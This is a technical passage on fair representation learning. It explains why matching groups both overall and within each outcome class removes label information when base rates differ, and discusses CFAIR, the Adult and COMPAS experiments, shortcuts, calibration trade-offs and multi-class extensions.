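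Φ₁ shows why the adversary needs the outcome. Φ₁ marks 45% of each group, so Z alone gives the adversary no information about the group. An adversary that also sees the outcome does best by guessing "b" when Z = 1 and "a" when Z = 0. Among repayers this is wrong for 65% of group a and 20% of group b, and among non-repayers it is wrong for 15% and 70%. These error rates add up to 1.7, so D = 2 − 1.7 = 0.3, the sum of the 0.15 gap in true-positive rates and the 0.15 gap in false-positive rates. Madras and colleagues prove that for any predictor on Z, the best adversary's D is at least the sum of these two gaps. As with overall matching, a weak adversary can make a representation look fairer than it is.

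CFAIR, the method in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, uses two adversaries, one for the positives and one for the negatives. It also replaces every ordinary error rate with a balanced one, so that both groups count equally for each adversary, and positives and negatives count equally for the predictor. On the Adult dataset, where 24.6% of people earn more than 50,000 dollars, predicting a low income for everyone gives an ordinary error rate of 0.246 but a balanced error rate of 0.5, the same as guessing. Error rates are hard to minimise directly, so CFAIR minimises log-loss with each example weighted by how rare its class is.

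Shi and colleagues compute distance covariance within each class and take a weighted average, in which a class that makes up a share ρ of the population gets a weight proportional to ρ⁴. With the proportions in Adult, high earners would get about 1% of the total weight. The penalty still reaches zero only if both classes match, but at any practical strength it would equalize false-positive rates much more than true-positive rates.

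All of these methods need the outcome of every person in the training data. A credit bureau without repayment records can match the groups overall but not within each class, and lenders usually learn about repayment only for the loans they made. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras and colleagues got better results on new tasks when they switched off the prediction loss and trained only on reconstruction and the adversary, but the adversary still needed outcome labels.

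Exact matching for one outcome guarantees nothing about a different one. Madras and colleagues measured the gaps that remain on such new tasks, using records of more than 60,000 patients grouped by age above or below 70. They trained an encoder to match the two groups within each class of a yes/no index of illness, then froze it and trained ordinary classifiers on Z to predict ten other outcomes, each a type of insurance claim. The sum of the true-positive and false-positive gaps was about 20% lower on average than for classifiers trained directly on the records, and on seven of the ten tasks it was lower than with any of the four comparison methods. But it was still 0.28 on one task and 0.44 on another.

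*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) gives a statistical guarantee for the outcome used in training, again assuming its labels are available. The method bounds the selection gap among positives by a chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ/2, and does the same among negatives, so both bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

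### The experiments on Adult and COMPAS

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* reports CFAIR's results on Adult, with men and women as the groups, and on COMPAS, with white and Black defendants. The COMPAS data had 4,320 training and 1,852 test records. The reoffending rate was 40.0% for white defendants, 52.9% for Black defendants and 46.7% overall.

The comparison covered five networks with the same basic architecture:

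- CFAIR
- CFAIR-EO, which balances the adversaries' errors but not the predictor's
- the method of Madras and colleagues
- the method of Edwards and Storkey, which aims at overall matching
- a network with no fairness penalty.

The weight on the penalty ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 on Adult and from 0.1 to 10 on COMPAS.

On Adult, all three within-class methods reduced the equalized-odds gap (the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates) to a small value and narrowed the selection gap. The method of Edwards and Storkey narrowed the selection gap most, as expected from its objective. CFAIR-EO reduced the equalized-odds gap more than the method of Madras and colleagues did. The paper attributes this to CFAIR-EO's two separate adversaries and its use of log-loss. Madras and colleagues argued against log-loss because it can mislead an adversary when one group is much larger, but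 CFAIR-EO's weights correct for group size.

Men's and women's error rates differed by about 0.12 under every method except CFAIR, which almost eliminated the difference at a weight of 1,000. The formula for the error difference may explain this. A network trained with an ordinary loss on Adult misses many high earners but wrongly flags few low earners, so 1 − t is much larger than f, and the groups' error rates differ even if equalized odds holds. CFAIR's balanced loss brings 1 − t and f closer together. However, the sum of the two groups' error rates clearly rose, probably because most people in Adult are low earners and the balanced loss flags more of them by mistake.

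On COMPAS, every method lost accuracy as the penalty weight grew, but CFAIR lost least. The balanced loss reduces accuracy only slightly there because the outcomes are already nearly balanced. Both experiments measured the gaps only for the predictor trained together with the encoder, so the gaps are little evidence of what another user could do with the same features. Researchers still use both within-class methods, CFAIR-EO and a version of the one by Madras and colleagues, as baselines. In 2026, Shi and colleagues' method ranked first or second in 30 of 48 comparisons of accuracy and fairness against these and other methods.

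### Differences in severity inside a class

Zamani and colleagues assume that the group affects a person's record only through the outcome. Under that assumption, the records already match across groups within each outcome class, and so does anything computed from them. Training for within-class matching therefore matters only when the records of people with the same outcome differ between groups.

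Suppose the outcome is a disease and each group has 100 patients who have it. In group a, 20 of them are severely ill, and in group b, 60 are. A representation that records severity accurately would mark 20 patients in one group and 60 in the other, which violates within-class matching. An encoder that satisfies the condition could mark 40 in each group instead:

| | Severe, marked | Mild, marked | Severe, unmarked | Mild, unmarked |
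|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Group b | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Half of the marked patients in group a are severely ill, and all of those in group b are. A hospital that gave intensive treatment to marked patients would treat 20 mild cases in group a unnecessarily and miss 20 severe cases in group b. Parikh and colleagues illustrate the same problem, in which the encoder has to map patients of different severity to the same features, and those features then mean different things in the two groups.

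No encoder can avoid this, because among the positives, within-class matching is the same as overall matching. Zhao and Gordon's bound therefore applies to the positives, with severity as the outcome. The two groups' error rates in judging severity must add up to at least 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the encoder in the table reaches that minimum with an error rate of 0.2 in each group. Within-class matching thus avoids the error that unequal base rates force for the recorded outcome, but not for a finer outcome whose rates differ between the groups inside a class.

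The prediction loss does not preserve information about severity either. *On the Within-class Variation Issue in Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2024) points out that a yes/no diagnosis contains no information about differences between patients who share it. If a model swaps the scores of a mild and an advanced case with the same diagnosis, its total loss stays the same. An encoder can therefore mix up mild and advanced cases to satisfy the penalty without increasing its prediction loss.

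*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) gives an example in which within-class matching selects the wrong feature. In a version with hospitals as the groups, a patient is ill when a quantity c is at least 0. Each record contains two numbers: c plus the hospital's offset, and the offset itself. The offset is 1 at hospital A and 2 at hospital B. Among the ill, c lies between 1 and 3 at A and between 0 and 2 at B, so the first number lies between 2 and 4 at both. Among the healthy, the first number lies between −1 and 1 at both. The first number alone therefore satisfies within-class matching, and a cutoff of 1.5 classifies everyone correctly. At a new hospital with an offset of 0, however, this cutoff misses 75% of the ill. Subtracting the second number from the first gives c, which works at every hospital but violates within-class matching because the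 ill really do have different values of c at A and B.

Mahajan and colleagues prove that the condition does not lead to this mistake if c has the same distribution within each class at every hospital. Even so, in a simulation that met this requirement, three within-class methods scored only 56% to 65% in a new setting, compared with 58% for ordinary training. Matching people with the same value of the stable feature raised the score to 78%, but researchers rarely know which people those are.

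Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, try to estimate it. Their method learns three typical patterns for each diagnosis and aligns patients from different groups mainly when they fit the same pattern. On 34,809 chest X-rays from eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity, it lowered the average equalized-odds gap from 15.4% to 10.9% with little loss of accuracy. Without the pattern-guided alignment, the gap was 14.3%. This comparison shows that aligning patients helped, but it doesn't show that the patterns did. A version with a single pattern per diagnosis would align all patients with the same label alike. Sun and colleagues tried one while choosing their settings but report no fairness results for it.

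### Shortcuts

Some of the group information that within-class matching removes is a *shortcut*, a feature that accompanies the outcome in the training data but has no medical or causal connection to it. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, study a well-known case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect drains instead of collapsed lungs. Such a model fails on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. If the group is whether a patient has a drain, within-class matching requires patients with a collapsed lung to have the same distribution of Z with or without a drain, which is what a doctor would want.

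Parikh and colleagues found that ordinary training encoded more about patients' demographic groups than accurate prediction required, and that within-class matching removed some of this information with little loss of predictive performance. They still object to removing all of it, because the matching penalty also erases real differences between patients, such as other diseases they have.

Kina and Petersen doubt that the encoder is the right place to intervene. They trained a network on X-rays in which 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, was 0.995 when drains and illness went together and 0.23, far worse than guessing, when the association was reversed. Recalibrating the finished model's scores separately for patients with and without a drain, as if the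 disease were equally common in both groups, gave 0.73 in each case. This beat the penalties that push features towards within-class matching. The features had evidently kept the diagnostic information, and the problem was in how the final scoring step used it. However, the test set had only 100 images, and recalibration requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. For a protected characteristic, that would mean using the person's group to make each decision.

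Veitch and colleagues give a more principled reason for within-class matching. They ask for predictions that would stay the same if a person's group, and everything in the record that the group affects, were different. They prove that such predictions satisfy within-class matching when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes what an X-ray shows. When the features cause the outcome and an unobserved common cause links the outcome and the group, such predictions satisfy overall matching instead. They warn that enforcing the wrong condition may discard more information than necessary.

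Their argument fits the drains well but doesn't settle the case of severity. If members of group b are more severely ill because they reach a doctor later, then the group affects severity, and a predictor that met the criterion would ignore that part of it. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge which associations are spurious in a given application. The analyst can't judge this from the training data alone, because a drain and a real difference in severity both appear as features that differ between groups among people with the same label. Where hospitals record severity, an encoder could match the groups within each grade of illness instead of within the whole class, which would remove the drains and keep the information about severity.

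## Why both conditions together remove the label

Under within-class matching, a yes/no decision made from Z selects the two groups at rates that differ by Δp(t − f), where Δp is the difference in base rates and t and f are the decision's true-positive and false-positive rates. Overall matching requires this gap to be zero. If the base rates differ, both conditions can hold only when t = f, so the decision approves repayers and non-repayers at the same rate. The theorem extends this result from one decision to anything computed from Z.

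### The proof for any set of values

Let S be any set of values of Z, for example the values for which a bank approves a loan. Write t_g for the probability that a positive in group g has a value in S, and f_g for the same probability among the negatives of group g. The law of total probability splits each group by outcome:

$$P(Z\in S\mid G=a)=p_a\,t_a+(1-p_a)\,f_a,\qquad P(Z\in S\mid G=b)=p_b\,t_b+(1-p_b)\,f_b.$$

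The rest of the proof takes five steps, most of which use up one premise.

1. The two equations have only two terms each because the outcome is yes/no.
2. Within-class matching gives t_a = t_b and f_a = f_b, so both groups share a single t and a single f.
3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives P(Z ∈ S | G = a) − P(Z ∈ S | G = b) = Δp(t − f). This is only arithmetic.
4. Overall matching makes the left side zero, so Δp(t − f) = 0.
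5. The base rates differ, so Δp is not zero, and dividing by it leaves t = f.

Since S could be any set of values, Z has the same distribution among the positives as among the negatives, so Z is independent of Y.

Step 5 requires only that the base-rate gap is not zero, so the conclusion is the same for the gap of 0.086 in the Californian census data as for the 0.3 of the running example. The proof also makes no assumptions about X or how the encoder works, so it covers encoders that use the group column, encoders that use random numbers, and features picked by hand.

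In the running example, suppose one feature in Z is either "high" or "low" and within-class matching holds. If t is the share of repayers with a high value and f the share of non-repayers, the groups' shares of high values differ by 0.3 × (t − f), which is zero only if t = f. For instance, the feature could be high for 120 of the 600 repayers and 80 of the 400 non-repayers in group a, and for 60 of the 300 repayers and 140 of the 700 non-repayers in group b. That is 20% of each class in each group, and 200 people per group. Of the 400 people with a high value, 180 (45%) repay, the same share as among all 2,000 people.

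Another way to see the result is to treat t and f as unknowns. Under within-class matching, the groups' shares of high values are s_a = 0.6t + 0.4f and s_b = 0.3t + 0.7f. These are two equations in two unknowns, and solving them gives

$$f=2s_b-s_a,\qquad t=\frac{0.7\,s_a-0.4\,s_b}{0.3}.$$

So anyone who knows the base rates can use the two group totals to work out how a feature is distributed among repayers and non-repayers, without seeing any outcomes. For Φ₂, the totals of 56% and 38% give f = 0.2 and t = 0.8. If the two totals are equal, both formulas give that number, so t = f. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would have the same right-hand side, and the totals could not determine t and f separately.

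### Both outcome classes have to match

Step 2 uses within-class matching twice, once for the positives and once for the negatives. Dropping either half allows a representation to be informative about the label. Suppose Φ₅ marks all 600 repayers in group a, and all 300 repayers plus 300 of the 700 non-repayers in group b. It marks 600 people in each group and every repayer in both, so it matches the groups overall and among repayers. It is also informative, since 75% of the people it marks repay and none of the others do. The groups differ only among non-repayers, where Φ₅ marks none in group a and 43% in group b.

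A representation can also keep information about the label if it is matched overall and among non-repayers, but not among repayers. For example, an encoder that marks 300 repayers in each group and nobody else matches overall and among non-repayers, and everyone it marks repays. It isn't matched among repayers because it marks half of them in group a and all of them in group b.

*Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) examines which combinations of seven fairness criteria are possible for yes/no decisions. The criteria include demographic parity and, separately, the two halves of equalized odds, which are equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. A combination counts as possible only if the decisions can still vary over a range, for a range of unequal base rates, which excludes constant and perfect decisions. Every pair of criteria passes this test. Demographic parity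 is therefore compatible with either half of equalized odds and conflicts only with the two together.

### The proof with mean embeddings

Matsui Smola and Smola prove the theorem with kernels, the similarity functions used in MMD. Every kernel k has a map φ that turns a value z into a vector, often with infinitely many coordinates, such that k(z, z′) is the dot product of φ(z) and φ(z′). A distribution is represented by its *mean embedding*, the average of φ(Z) over that distribution. The MMD between two distributions is the distance between their mean embeddings.

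Let μ_g be the mean embedding of Z in group g, and μ_{y,g} the mean embedding among the people in group g with outcome y. The proof uses three kinds of difference:

- δ = μ_a − μ_b compares the groups overall.
- δ_1 = μ_{1,a} − μ_{1,b} and δ_0 = μ_{0,a} − μ_{0,b} compare the groups among positives and among negatives.
- ω = μ_{1,b} − μ_{0,b} compares the positives with the negatives inside group b. This is the predictive signal.

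Mean embeddings are averages, so the law of total probability applies to them too. Group a has μ_a = p_a μ_{1,a} + (1 − p_a) μ_{0,a}. Replacing μ_{1,a} by μ_{1,b} + δ_1 and μ_{0,a} by μ_{0,b} + δ_0, and then subtracting μ_b = p_b μ_{1,b} + (1 − p_b) μ_{0,b}, gives

$$\delta=p_a\,\delta_1+(1-p_a)\,\delta_0+\Delta p\,\omega.$$

This identity holds for every representation, matched or not. It splits the overall difference between the groups into a part from differences among positives, a part from differences among negatives, and a part that exists because the groups contain positives and negatives in different proportions. For a representation with the values 0 and 1, every term is a multiple of the same vector, φ(1) − φ(0), so each reduces to a difference between two shares of Z = 1. The encoders of the running example then look like this:

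| Encoder | δ | p_a δ_1 | (1 − p_a) δ_0 | Δp ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ₁ (matches overall) | 0 | −0.090 | −0.060 | 0.150 |
| Φ₂ (matches within each class) | 0.180 | 0 | 0 | 0.180 |
| Φ₃ (matches overall) | 0 | −0.150 | −0.086 | 0.236 |
| Φ₅ (matches overall and among repayers) | 0 | 0 | −0.171 | 0.171 |
| 20% of every cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Φ₁, Φ₃ and Φ₅ match overall because their differences within the classes exactly cancel the last term. The more signal an encoder has in group b, the larger these differences must be. Φ₂ has no differences within the classes, so its signal appears in full as an overall difference between the groups.

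Matching the groups overall makes δ zero, and matching them within each outcome class makes δ_1 and δ_0 zero, so the identity reduces to Δp ω = 0. Since the base rates differ, Δp is not zero, so ω = 0. This means the positives and negatives of group b have the same mean embedding.

The last step, from equal mean embeddings to equal distributions, requires a *characteristic* kernel, one that gives different distributions different mean embeddings. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the linear kernel is not, because its mean embedding is the ordinary average. Suppose Z = 0 for every non-repayer, and Z is −1 or 1, with equal probability, for every repayer. The average of Z is zero in every cell, so with a linear kernel δ, δ_1, δ_0 and ω are all zero, as is a training penalty built on that kernel. But Z² equals Y, so a bank that squares Z predicts repayment perfectly. With the Gaussian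 kernel and γ = 1, the squared MMD between the groups is 0.070, so this kernel detects the violation of overall matching.

With a characteristic kernel, the positives and negatives of group b have the same distribution of Z. Within-class matching then implies the same for group a.

The kernel proof gives the same result as the proof with sets, but it is more useful in practice. A developer can estimate the length of every vector in the identity from a sample. When the matching is imperfect, the small remaining values of δ, δ_1 and δ_0 limit the size of ω. A characteristic kernel also covers infinitely many comparisons at once. This matters because no finite list of criteria can certify that two groups match, as Matsui Smola and Smola also prove.

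### What a predictor can still achieve

The two conditions make all four distributions of Z equal, those of repayers and non-repayers in group a and in group b. Z is therefore independent of the *pair* (Y, G), which is stronger than being independent of each separately. For any function h with a finite average, such as a credit score computed from Z, the average of h(Z) is the same in all four cells. Every common measure of predictive performance then takes the value that it would have for a predictor with no data:

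| Measure, for predictors that see only Z | General value | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate minus false-positive rate | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | p | 0.45 |
| Lowest possible error rate | min(p, 1 − p) | 0.45 |
| Lowest possible squared error of a probability forecast | p(1 − p) | 0.2475 |
| Lowest possible log-loss of a probability forecast | H(Y) | 0.993 bits |

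Here p is the base rate of the whole population, which is 0.45 when the two groups are the same size. The scores of repayers and non-repayers come from the same distribution, so the AUROC is one half (counting ties as half) and every threshold gives a true-positive rate equal to its false-positive rate.

A decision that approves a share t of repayers and the same share of non-repayers has an error rate of p(1 − t) + (1 − p)t, which is 0.45 + 0.10t in the running example. The error rate is lowest at t = 0, which means lending to nobody and being wrong about the 45% who would have repaid. If more than half of the population repaid, lending to everyone would minimize it.

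A bank that cares about profit has the same choice. If it earns 300 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 200 on a default, the average loan earns 25 dollars, so the bank does best lending to everyone. If a default costs 300 dollars, the average loan loses 30 dollars, so it does best lending to nobody. Using Z to choose among applicants never helps, because every group the bank could select this way repays at the same 45% rate.

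Suppose the bank also knows each applicant's group. Because Z is independent of the pair, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y=1\mid Z\in S,\,G=g)=\frac{p_g\,P(Z\in S\mid Y=1,G=g)}{P(Z\in S\mid G=g)}=p_g.$$

The fraction simplifies because the two probabilities of S are equal. The best forecast is 0.6 for everyone in group a and 0.3 for everyone in group b, whatever their values of Z. To minimize errors, a bank would lend to all of group a and none of group b, which would cut its error rate from 0.45 to 0.35 using group membership alone. So when an encoder meets both conditions, Z tells a bank that knows group membership nothing more about the label, and the bank's most accurate policy is to discriminate completely.

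The information identity used earlier for overall matching, I(Z;Y) + I(Z;G|Y) = I(Z;G) + I(Z;Y|G), is not enough to prove the theorem. Together, the two conditions make I(Z;G) and I(Z;G|Y) zero, which leaves I(Z;Y) = I(Z;Y|G). A perfect representation, Z = Y, also satisfies this equation if the base rates are equal, because the group then makes no difference to how much information Z contains about Y. I(Z;Y) drops to zero only because the base rates differ, and the identity does not use that premise.

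### What the representation can still contain

A representation Z that meets both conditions can still vary from person to person. It can record any feature that has the same distribution in all four cells defined by outcome and group. For example, if half of the people in each cell were born in an even-numbered month, Z can record whether a person was born in such a month. Z can record many such features at once, provided that their joint distribution is also the same in all four cells.

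This matters for training methods that add a reconstruction error to the objective. An encoder could keep enough of each record to reconstruct it well, yet keep nothing about repayment, so low reconstruction error is not evidence that label information has survived. The surviving features could still help predict an outcome unrelated to repayment and group.

Z can even determine the label when combined with information the bank does not have. Suppose the records show who will repay, and the encoder tosses a fair coin for each person, setting Z = Y on heads and Z = 1 − Y on tails. Then Z = 1 for half of the people in every cell, so both conditions hold, and Z alone does not help predict Y. But anyone who has both Z and the coin tosses can recover every outcome. A one-time pad, a form of encryption, hides a message in the same way. The theorem covers predictors that use Z, alone or with the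 group, but not predictors that combine Z with other records.

### Versions for scores and single decisions

The result closest to this theorem is Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's result for scores. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, do the subtraction in step 3 for a single yes/no decision and get the same product of the base-rate gap and t − f. They also state a version for any kind of outcome, but it is too broad because an informative decision can satisfy both conditions when there are three outcomes.

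The result for scores does not rule out an informative representation. If a representation Z matches the groups overall and one score computed from it also satisfies the within-class condition, that score carries no information about the label, but Z can still be informative, and another predictor could use it well. Parikh and colleagues state incompatibilities of this kind, between a condition on Z and a criterion for the score computed from it. They begin by assuming that the score depends on the group, but the argument needs it to depend on the outcome, since overall matching already makes every score independent of the group.

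The opposite mixed case is a bank that uses Φ₂, which matches the groups within each class. If a regulator also required demographic parity, the bank would have to lend to people with Z = 1 and Z = 0 equally often, for example by lottery. Its decisions would then be useless, even though Φ₂ still contains label information.

### Calibration and the perfect predictor

The best-known impossibility theorems are about calibration rather than overall matching. A score is *calibrated* within groups when, for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 have a positive outcome, and likewise for every other score. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a calibrated score can also give positives the same average score in both groups, and negatives the same average score in both groups, only if the base rates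 are equal or the data allow perfect prediction.

The same subtraction explains both their theorem and the one about representations. Let m_1 and m_0 be the average scores of positives and negatives, which the balance conditions make equal across the groups. Splitting each group by outcome and subtracting gives

$$E[\text{score}\mid G=a]-E[\text{score}\mid G=b]=\Delta p\,(m_1-m_0).$$

If the score is calibrated, its average in each group equals the base rate, so the left side is Δp. In the running example, 0.3 = 0.3 × (m_1 − m_0), so m_1 − m_0 = 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, every positive must score 1 and every negative 0, which separates the classes completely. Overall matching instead makes the left side zero, so 0 = 0.3 × (m_1 − m_0), and positives and negatives must have the same average score.

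The condition behind calibration is *sufficiency*: people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome whichever group they belong to. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan showed that it conflicts with each of the two matching conditions as well. Matsui Smola and Smola work out what each pair of conditions permits when base rates differ:

| Conditions on the score | Constant score | Perfect score | Scores that satisfy both |
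|---|---|---|---|
| Overall and within-class matching | satisfies both | fails overall matching | only scores independent of the outcome |
| Within-class matching and sufficiency | fails sufficiency | satisfies both | only perfect scores |
| Overall matching and sufficiency | fails sufficiency | fails overall matching | none |

A constant score fails sufficiency because the same score goes with a 60% chance of repayment in one group and a 30% chance in the other. The last row holds because, under sufficiency, the repayment chances implied by the scores average to each group's base rate. Overall matching would make these averages equal, but the base rates differ.

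Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes/no decisions. Let PPV be the positive predictive value, the share of positive decisions that turn out to be correct, and let FPR and FNR be the false-positive and false-negative rates. In any group with base rate p,

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

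If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false-negative rate, each group's false-positive rate is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the share of the group with a positive label. Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, using 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. This makes p/(1 − p) 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. A tool with equal positive predictive values and equal false-negative rates would therefore have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

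This theorem does not rule out a perfect predictor, or any other decision rule without false positives, because PPV = 1 makes the false-positive rate zero in every group. A lender that approves half of the repayers in each group and nobody else has equal error rates and a PPV of 1 in both groups. It still fails overall matching, since it approves 30% of group a and 15% of group b. Chouldechova left demographic parity out of the analysis, finding it hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

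*The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) reports that COMPAS classified 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of white defendants as high risk, a gap of 24.0 percentage points. The gap in reoffending rates was only 12.1 points. Under equalized odds, the gap in high-risk classifications cannot exceed the gap in reoffending rates, so these group totals alone are enough to rule out equal error rates.

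Miconi proved that equal error rates, equal predictive values, and an equal ratio of positive predictions to actual positives are mutually exclusive unless the predictor is perfect or trivial. He suggested testing any proposed fairness measure by asking whether a perfect predictor would meet it, and he noted that equal prediction rates fail this test. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) lists this as a flaw of demographic parity, which rules out perfect classifiers whenever the outcome is correlated with the group.

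A perfect predictor satisfies within-class matching, but its selection gap is the largest that within-class matching allows, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem about representations.

Better data therefore eases some of these conflicts and worsens others. Miconi observes that his three criteria come closer to agreement as the predictor's errors shrink. But under within-class matching, better prediction raises t − f and widens the gap that overall matching forbids. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved a similar result for models trained without a fairness constraint. As such a model's loss approaches the best possible loss, its scores become calibrated within groups, and the groups' average scores move towards their base rates. In the running example these averages would be 0.6 and 0.3, so the scores would violate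 overall matching by the full base-rate gap. The paper's lower bound on the violation of within-class matching also depends on how noisy the outcome is, because a noise-free outcome permits a perfect score, which satisfies that condition. The bound for overall matching does not depend on noise, so the violation remains even when the outcome is perfectly predictable.

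## The assumptions, one by one

The theorem makes four assumptions, none of them about the encoder. The base rates differ between the groups, the outcome is yes/no, the matching covers the whole distribution of Z and not just its average, and both kinds of matching hold in the same population. If any one of these fails, a representation can satisfy the other three and still predict the label.

### Unequal base rates

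If 45% of each group repays, the perfect representation, Z = Y, equals 1 for 45% of each group. Within each group, it equals 1 for every repayer and 0 for every non-repayer. Its distribution is therefore the same across groups, both overall and within each outcome class, and it keeps all the information about the label.

Representations matched both overall and within each outcome class can keep information about the label only if the groups' base rates are exactly equal. But if the base rates differ by 0.001, an encoder that marks 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups would mark only 0.06 percentage points more of one group than of the other, and an audit of a few thousand people could not detect that difference. For gaps this small, the version of the theorem for approximate matching matters much more than the exact one.

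Matsui Smola and Smola also assume that both outcomes occur in both groups, which the theorem doesn't need. Suppose the outcome is ovarian cancer, group a is women and group b is men. No men have the cancer, so within-class matching restricts only healthy people. Let p_a be the share of women with the cancer, t the share of patients with a high value of some feature, and f the share of healthy people with a high value. The feature is high for a share p_a t + (1 − p_a) f of the women and a share f of the men. Overall matching makes these two shares equal, so p_a(t − f) = 0. Since p_a is above zero, t = f.

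### More than two outcome classes

Suppose the bank records three outcomes: a customer repays on time, repays late or defaults. An encoder gives each person a high or low value of Z, assigning the high value to 90% of those who repay on time, 50% of those who repay late and 10% of those who default.

| People with a high value | Repay late | Repay on time | Default | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 250 of 500 | 270 of 300 | 20 of 200 | 540 of 1,000 |
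| Group b | 150 of 300 | 360 of 400 | 30 of 300 | 540 of 1,000 |

The groups match within each of the three classes, and overall 54% of each group has a high value of Z. Z is still very useful for predicting default. In group a, 4% of people with a high value default, compared with 39% of those with a low value. In group b, the figures are 6% and 59%. A bank that lends only to people with a high value would approve 54% of each group and avoid nine tenths of the defaults.

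This is possible because overall matching supplies only one equation. Write q for the share of a class that has a high value. Group a has 20 percentage points more late payers than group b, 10 points fewer on-time payers and 10 points fewer defaulters, so the groups match overall when

$$0.2\,q_{\text{late}}-0.1\,q_{\text{on time}}-0.1\,q_{\text{default}}=0.$$

The only requirement is therefore that the share among late payers equal the average of the other two shares. Z cannot distinguish late payers from an even mixture of on-time payers and defaulters, but it can separate on-time payers from defaulters as well as the records allow.

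Under these conditions, for any two groups a and b, two mixtures of classes must have the same distribution of Z. One mixture contains the classes that are more common in group a, and the other contains those that are more common in group b, with each class weighted by the difference in its frequency between the groups. When there are only two classes, one mixture is the positives and the other is the negatives, so Z carries no information about the label.

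If the bank merges late and on-time payers into one class, "repaid", the outcome becomes yes/no and the theorem applies again. The example is consistent with the theorem because the groups no longer match within the merged class. Among repayers, 65% of group a have a high value, compared with 73% of group b. Whether an informative representation can meet both conditions therefore depends on how finely the bank records outcomes.

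### How many groups it takes

The same argument gives a rule for any number of classes K and any number of groups. Let p_{g,y} be the share of group g in class y. Under within-class matching, a set S of values of Z has a single probability q_y in class y, whatever the group. Overall matching then requires, for every pair of groups g and g′,

$$\sum_{y=1}^{K}(p_{g,y}-p_{g',y})\,q_y=0.$$

Setting all the q_y equal always solves these equations, because each group's shares add up to 1. If there are no other solutions, the representation must lose all information about the label.

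The entries of each difference vector, p_g − p_{g′}, add up to zero, so these vectors lie in a space of K − 1 dimensions. If they span that space, the equations hold only when all the q_y are equal, so Z is independent of Y. If they span fewer dimensions, there is also a solution with unequal q_y, and rescaling it to lie between 0 and 1 gives the shares for an encoder like the one in the loan example. The two conditions therefore always remove all information about the label if and only if the differences between the groups' base-rate vectors span K − 1 dimensions. Otherwise, an informative representation is possible in principle, though a particular set of records may not contain enough information to build one.

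With m groups, at most m − 1 of the differences in base rates are independent, so the theorem requires at least as many groups as classes. Two groups are enough only for a yes/no outcome. In that case, adding groups never weakens the theorem, because it requires only one pair of groups with different base rates.

Adding a third group to the loan example rules out more encoders only if its base rates differ in a new direction. Suppose 40% of group c repays late, 50% repays on time, and 10% defaults. The encoder would give a high value to 66% of group c, compared with 54% of groups a and b, and no set of shares that differ by outcome would match all three groups. If instead 10% of group c repaid late, 50% repaid on time, and 40% defaulted, the encoder would give a high value to exactly 54% of the group. The difference in base rates between groups a and c would then be twice the difference between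 groups a and b, so group c would add no new equation.

Parikh and colleagues state a broader result than this rule permits. Their first corollary is that if group prevalences differ, overall matching is incompatible with separation (the within-class condition for a score) "even for multiple classes". In the loan example, all three prevalences differ, yet every score computed from Z satisfies separation, so the extension to multiple classes is false in general. The corollary as written holds only because it assumes a score that depends on the group, which overall matching never allows.

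Parikh and colleagues argue in their proof that the groups' true-positive or false-positive rates must differ. That is correct if one class counts as positive and all the others as negative. If the bank predicts "on time" for everyone with a high value, the true-positive rate is 90% in both groups, but the false-positive rate is 39% in group a (270 of 700) and 30% in group b (180 of 600). But separation, as they define it, compares people within each class and never pools late payers with defaulters. Their conclusion holds under the stronger requirement that the groups match in every such one-against-the-rest comparison, because the theorem for yes/no outcomes then applies to each class in turn. All the outcomes in their experiments are yes/no, so the mistake doesn't affect their measurements.

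### Continuous outcomes

An outcome measured in dollars has a huge number of possible values, but two groups still give only one equation. To extend the loan example, suppose everyone borrows 10,000 dollars and the three classes are people who repay less than 2,000, between 2,000 and 8,000, and more than 8,000. The encoder gives a high value to 10%, 50% and 90% of the people in these classes, respectively. If it ignores where a person falls within a class, the groups match at every exact amount repaid as well as overall, but people with a high value still repay more on average.

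With such outcomes, the counterpart of unequal base rates is a difference between the groups' outcome distributions. In its general form, Zhao's lower bound on the groups' errors under equal predictions is the *Wasserstein distance* between these distributions. This distance measures how far one group's outcomes would have to move to reproduce the other group's distribution. It is at least as large as the difference between the groups' average outcomes, and it is zero exactly when the outcome is independent of the group.

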